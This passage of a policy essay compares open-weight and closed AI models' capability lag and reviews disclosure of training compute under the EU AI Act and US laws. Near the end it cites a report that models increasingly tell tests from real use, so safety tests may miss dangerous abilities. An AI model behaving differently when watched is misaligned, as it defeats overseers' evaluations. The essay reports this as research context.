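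Epoch AI's 2026 figure is the average of the lags it measured for each day of the period. To find a day's lag, it took the best open-weight model so far and counted the time since the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because test scores are noisy, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

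The 5 per cent rule is a generous test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On a strict comparison, Kimi had caught up only with GPT-5, but the 5 per cent rule may credit it with catching Gemini 3 Pro as well. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, the average lag rose from four months to six.

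Epoch AI thinks its figures for the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers can't see in advance, which suggests some developers tune their models to public tests. Closed labs also keep some of their best models private for a time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability instead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer exercises in which a model has to attack a simulated network by itself. AISI then looked for closed models that had done about as well as the open-weight ones.

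The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On one long exercise, a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

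The range applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the long exercise than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It also warned that the result did not show whether open developers could soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose gains were among the largest AISI had seen.

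Later results put open-weight models slightly further behind. In September 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October it placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on its own index of cybersecurity skills. Both measures are narrower than the Capabilities Index, so they don't show that the general lag has grown since May.

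### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of test alone can double the measured lag. Four comparisons of GLM-5.2 with older closed models each gave a different lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared general ability using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, averaged four tests of work such as programming and web research.

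| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| Programming, research and office tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | AISI |

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

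In 2024, Epoch AI put the lag of open models at about a year. Open developers were then trying to match GPT-4, which took them 16 months. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time needed to match the first leading model of each new type has roughly halved from one type to the next. Matching the early chatbots took more than a year, the first reasoning model 8.5 months, and the first reliable agent, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 months. They used different tests for each period and acknowledged that their choice of tests was partly subjective.

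But a change of period can't fully explain the difference, since Epoch AI's three-month average also covers 2023 and 2024. The way of counting matters too. Suppose open developers match one closed model on the day a better one appears, then need 12 months to match the better one. Timing that gap gives a lag of 12 months, but averaging the lag across all the days gives 6, because it starts at zero and grows by a day every day. Counting near misses as matches lowers the average further.

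The measured lag depends just as much on how catching up is defined. Four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek-R1 had matched it on the AIME. But R1 was still behind on the wider set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, where the first open-weight model to match o1 was an update to R1 in May 2025.

All these measurements also start from the day a lab releases its model, which is usually some time after the lab finished it. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4's training ended 218 days before its release. Open developers took about 16 months to match GPT-4 counting from its release, or about 23 months counting from the end of training. For the first seven of those 23 months, OpenAI withheld the model itself as well as its size.

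### What else sets the lag

A lag of a few months doesn't by itself show that withholding has failed, because nobody has measured how long the lag would have been without it. If open-weight models trail by four months now, they might have trailed by one month had the labs published everything, or by three months and three weeks. Several other things also affect the lag, and some of them could conceal a real effect of secrecy.

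Followers have far fewer chips than the leading labs. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the combined total for MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.2. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This shortage would keep Chinese developers behind even if they knew every figure the American labs have. It also makes the short lag more surprising, so followers must be getting a good deal of help from somewhere.

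Followers learn some of what leading labs withhold by hiring their researchers. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to a smaller lab knows the token counts and, more usefully, what didn't work. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral, but notes that the best-funded labs also attract people from everyone else. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff movement probably helps the few followers that hire the right person more than it helps followers in general.

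Published research also helps followers catch up, as does knowing that a rival has succeeded. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months, although little about it was public. Epoch AI thinks this kind of copying can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Leading labs can also copy from their followers, most easily when the followers publish everything.

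Secrecy may still make followers use more compute than they otherwise would. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, and some of those experiments presumably repeat unpublished work by OpenAI or Anthropic. But the leading labs also use most of their compute for experiments, so much of this experimentation must address questions that nobody has answered yet.

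Followers may get their biggest help from the leaders' own products. In distillation, as the term is now used, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI calculated that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model.

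DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 94.3 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3. The gap was wider on difficult science questions, where the smaller model scored 62.1 per cent and R1 scored 71.5. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but not eliminate it. Distillation may also work better for common tasks than for the hardest ones. AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 at hacking but far behind the leading American models, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason.

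Distillation makes training-scale details less important, because a developer can train a model on Claude's answers without knowing Claude's size. Hiding the chain of thought, as OpenAI did with o1, would hinder this method in a way that withholding a parameter count would not. If distillation explains much of the short lag, followers could stay close behind labs that keep every figure secret.

The measured lag also depends on which companies choose to release their weights. Meta had been one of the main open developers until it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. Muse Spark scores 155.1 in Epoch AI's table, 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6 from the same month. If Meta had released the weights, the open-weight lag would probably have shrunk immediately, although no developer would have learned how to train a model any sooner. The measure also excludes closed followers, including the rivals that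 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have most reason to worry about.

The time a follower could save by knowing one model's figures has a rough upper limit. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, so a follower that waited for a rival's figures would need at least that long to produce a model using them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, so if Anthropic had published the figures for Opus 4.5 on the day of release, Moonshot could have caught up at most about 1.8 months sooner. This limit doesn't cover the combined effect of withholding the figures for every model since 2023, which may be larger. Moonshot might have planned Kimi K2.6 differently if it had known the sizes and token counts of three years of Claude models.

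### What comparison would isolate the effect

Comparing Meta's lag before and after the labs stopped publishing doesn't show the effect of secrecy, because Meta also changed. Its attempt to copy GPT-3, whose figures were public, appeared 23 months after the original, while its match for GPT-4, whose figures were secret, took 16 months. By 2024 Meta had many more chips and believed in scaling, and these two differences easily outweigh any effect of knowing a parameter count.

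In principle the labs could settle the question by lot. For each new model, they would toss a coin to decide whether to publish N, D, C and the rule behind them on the day of release or a year later. Researchers would then compare how long followers took to match the two groups of models. But there will never be enough models for this. A standard rule of thumb says that a reliable comparison of two averages needs about

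n ≈ 16 × (spread / difference)²

cases in each group. If lags typically vary by two months from one model to the next, detecting a delay of half a month would take 16 × (2/0.5)² = 256 models in each group. The leading labs release a few dozen between them in a year.

A more practical experiment would compare teams instead of models. Teams of similar experience would get the same chips and try to match a particular model. All could use public research and models, as real followers do, but only half would receive the target's training-scale details. The extra time and compute the other half needed would measure the effect of withholding those details. If completion times had a standard deviation of three weeks and the details saved two weeks, about 36 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would be affordable for small models but not at the scale of GPT-5,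 where mistakes cost the most and the details might be more useful.

The GPT-4 leak allows an easier test, which nobody seems to have carried out. Someone could ask the people who planned large models at Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and elsewhere in the summer of 2023 whether they believed the leaked numbers, and whether they changed a model's size or token count because of them. Cottier's interviews about GPT-3 covered developers who already had the figures, whereas these developers may have got them within a day. Planning documents from before and after 10 July 2023 would be better evidence than interviews, because people's memories of what they knew have probably changed in three years.

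## Telling regulators instead of the public

A lab that thinks publishing its model size, data and compute is dangerous has no obvious reason to hide them from everyone, because it could give the details in confidence to a government office that trains no models and still keep them from the developers it worries about. The European Union's AI Act has required roughly this kind of confidential disclosure since August 2025.

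### What labs must write down

The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover models that can do many different tasks. According to SAIG, the European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, the same cut-off Cottier used in his study of GPT-3's imitators.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer of such a model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can ask to see it, and so can national authorities. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of training data points, the compute, the training time and the energy used. The developer must also explain its main design choices and the reasons for them. These requirements cover N, D and C, and arguably the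 rule behind them, so a complete file would contain most of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report.

Article 78 requires officials who receive the file to keep it confidential, protecting trade secrets as well as public and national security. They may ask only for what they strictly need, and they must protect it from hackers and delete it once they have finished with it.

Companies that build products on a model are entitled to less information than the authorities. *Annex XII* gives them the architecture and the number of parameters, but does not mention training compute or the amount of training text. The developer can also invoke trade secrets. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that independent experts wrote in 2025, includes a documentation form. It gives the authorities the parameter count to two significant figures, but gives companies building on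 the model only a range, the highest of which is anything above a trillion.

The public gets a summary of the training content. The AI Office's template for this summary asks for the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Meta's smallest and largest Llama 3 models are both in the top band, since each was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token (6ND), while the largest took 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 50 times as much.

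| Who is asking | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities, on request | yes | yes | yes |
| Companies building on the model | yes, but only a range under the Code | public band only | no |
| The public | no | one of three bands | no |

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model counts as a systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore be entitled to less information about the training of an open-weight model than about that of a closed model of the same size.

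### The threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the Act, a model poses a systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. *Article 51* presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

A compute threshold does not correspond to any one model size. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 120N², so a model reaches the threshold at

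N = √(10²⁵ / 120) ≈ 289 billion parameters

At 400 tokens per parameter, which Epoch AI found to be typical of recent open-weight models, training compute C is 2,400N², and the parameter count N at which a model reaches the threshold falls to about 65 billion. A regulator who knew only the parameter count could easily misjudge which models are over the threshold.

Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the compute threshold, or after they learn that it will. A lab can use 6ND to estimate its training compute before it starts training, so the Commission may hear of a large model months before anyone can use it. That would give officials time to prepare without alerting the lab's rivals.

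The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute, so officials need the figures that labs withhold from the public. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that the model is not dangerous. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. A listed model would usually have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the Commission might have designated some that used less.

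### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documentation, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that refusing a request for information is itself punishable. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

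Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. That includes OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, but not GPT-5, which came out five days after the duties began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives it as 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions concerned safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. The Commission has not named the recipients. It was reviewing the replies by 11 October,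 according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Neither set, as Mondaq describes it, was mainly about parameter counts or compute. The AI Office can now get those figures from a reluctant lab, but the public has gained no new right to them. The office may struggle to use what it collects. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so an employee who knows that a lab has understated its compute can report it.

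### American laws

The United States briefly had a reporting rule too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about a fifth of the US threshold. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rules.

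California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds and duties. Under both laws, developers calculate for themselves whether they have passed the compute threshold. Neither law requires them to disclose their parameter count, token count or exact compute, even to officials.

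Another Californian law, AB 2013, comes closer to requiring disclosure of D. Developers must post summaries of their training datasets, including the number of data points, though a general range is enough. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubted that anyone could enforce such duties properly. A model can learn from a text without reproducing it, so outsiders who have only the finished model can hardly check what it was trained on. They thought that challenges to a false summary might have to come from people such as data workers and vendors, who know what they supplied.

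Training-scale details would be somewhat easier to check if labs published all of them, because the figures have to agree with one another and with the chip-hours used. A careful liar could still make them agree, but outsiders who see only a single broad range have nothing to compare it with.

### What public silence costs

When labs tell only regulators, everyone else has to trust the regulators' work. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute ranges from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which extends well below the European threshold and well above the American one. A journalist or rival who suspects that a developer has wrongly claimed to be under either threshold would have little evidence beyond the model's abilities.

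Estimates of energy use have the same problem. According to Wan and colleagues, AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, GPT-5's training would have used between 2 million and 2 billion kilowatt-hours, as much as 200 to 200,000 American homes use in a year. Newer chips are more efficient, so the true range is probably lower, but it is just as wide. Carbon emissions would be uncertain even if the compute were known, since AI21's estimate of its own emissions ran from 2 to 300 tonnes.

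The loss to safety research is less obvious. Suppose that models' success at some dangerous task really rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who has to use rough compute estimates will tend to find a flatter trend, because the errors scatter the models sideways on the graph. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the expected slope is

measured slope = true slope × s² / (s² + e²)

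where s is the spread of the models' true compute and e the typical error, both counted in powers of ten. Take s as 0.7. Epoch AI's least certain grade, within a factor of 31, corresponds to an e of about 0.9:

10 × 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.81) ≈ 3.8 points

With estimates that earn Epoch AI's best grade, meaning they are accurate to within a factor of 3, the researcher would find about 8.5 points. Bad figures could therefore make a danger that grows quickly with scale appear to grow slowly. Where Epoch AI has inferred compute from test scores, the exercise is also partly circular, because the researcher would be plotting one set of scores against another.

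Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to make companies more open about topics such as compute. Companies that had signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't, but the difference was mostly in areas such as usage policies.

### The case for limits

Labs reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. The formula from the unilateralist's curse gives a sense of the risk. If the AI Office and one authority in each of the 27 member states all held a lab's file, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be

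1 − 0.99²⁸ ≈ 25 per cent

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and national authorities hold a file only if they ask for it. The calculation is still a reasonable argument for keeping the file in one office, and for giving companies that build on a model a range instead of exact figures, since there may be thousands of them. But an office that holds every lab's file is also an attractive target for spies.

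The other objection is trade secrecy. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that the Act's documentation for high-risk systems, a separate category, may encroach on methods and datasets that developers would otherwise protect. Google's objection about combining FLOP and parameter counts is stronger, because Annex XI puts both numbers in the same file. That objection supports protecting the file well, but it hardly justifies refusing to write it.

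The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, describes a dilemma for governments. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but its findings support both sides of the argument about disclosure. Models increasingly improve through techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Training compute is therefore a less reliable guide to what a model can do than it once was, which weakens the case for making labs reveal it. On the other hand, models have become better at telling a test from real use, so safety tests may miss dangerous abilities. That makes any independent clue to a model's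 power, including its compute, more valuable.

### Confidential disclosure and motive

The European rules show that labs can withhold figures from the public to reduce hazards and still give them to a regulator. They are much less useful for working out why labs withhold the figures, because a lab afraid of reckless imitators and a lab afraid of competitors would both rather tell the AI Office than the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code of Practice, which has a form for reporting the figures they withhold from everyone else. But either kind of lab would probably have signed, since the law required the documentation anyway and the Code offered a convenient way to comply.

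A lab's refusal to tell regulators would be more informative than its refusal to tell the public, because the AI Office isn't going to train a rival model. xAI, which withholds its figures from the public, signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. Its objections were commercial and legal. It complained that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. But Meta refused to sign any of the Code in the summer of 2025, although it had already published the size, token count and compute of its largest Llama 3 model. A company can therefore reject the Code without having much to hide about scale.

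SB 53 has a redaction rule that would better test labs' motives, though it doesn't apply to these figures. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, a developer may redact parts of the documents it must publish, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why. If California added training compute to the required reports, each lab that wanted to withhold the number would have to state its reason on the record.
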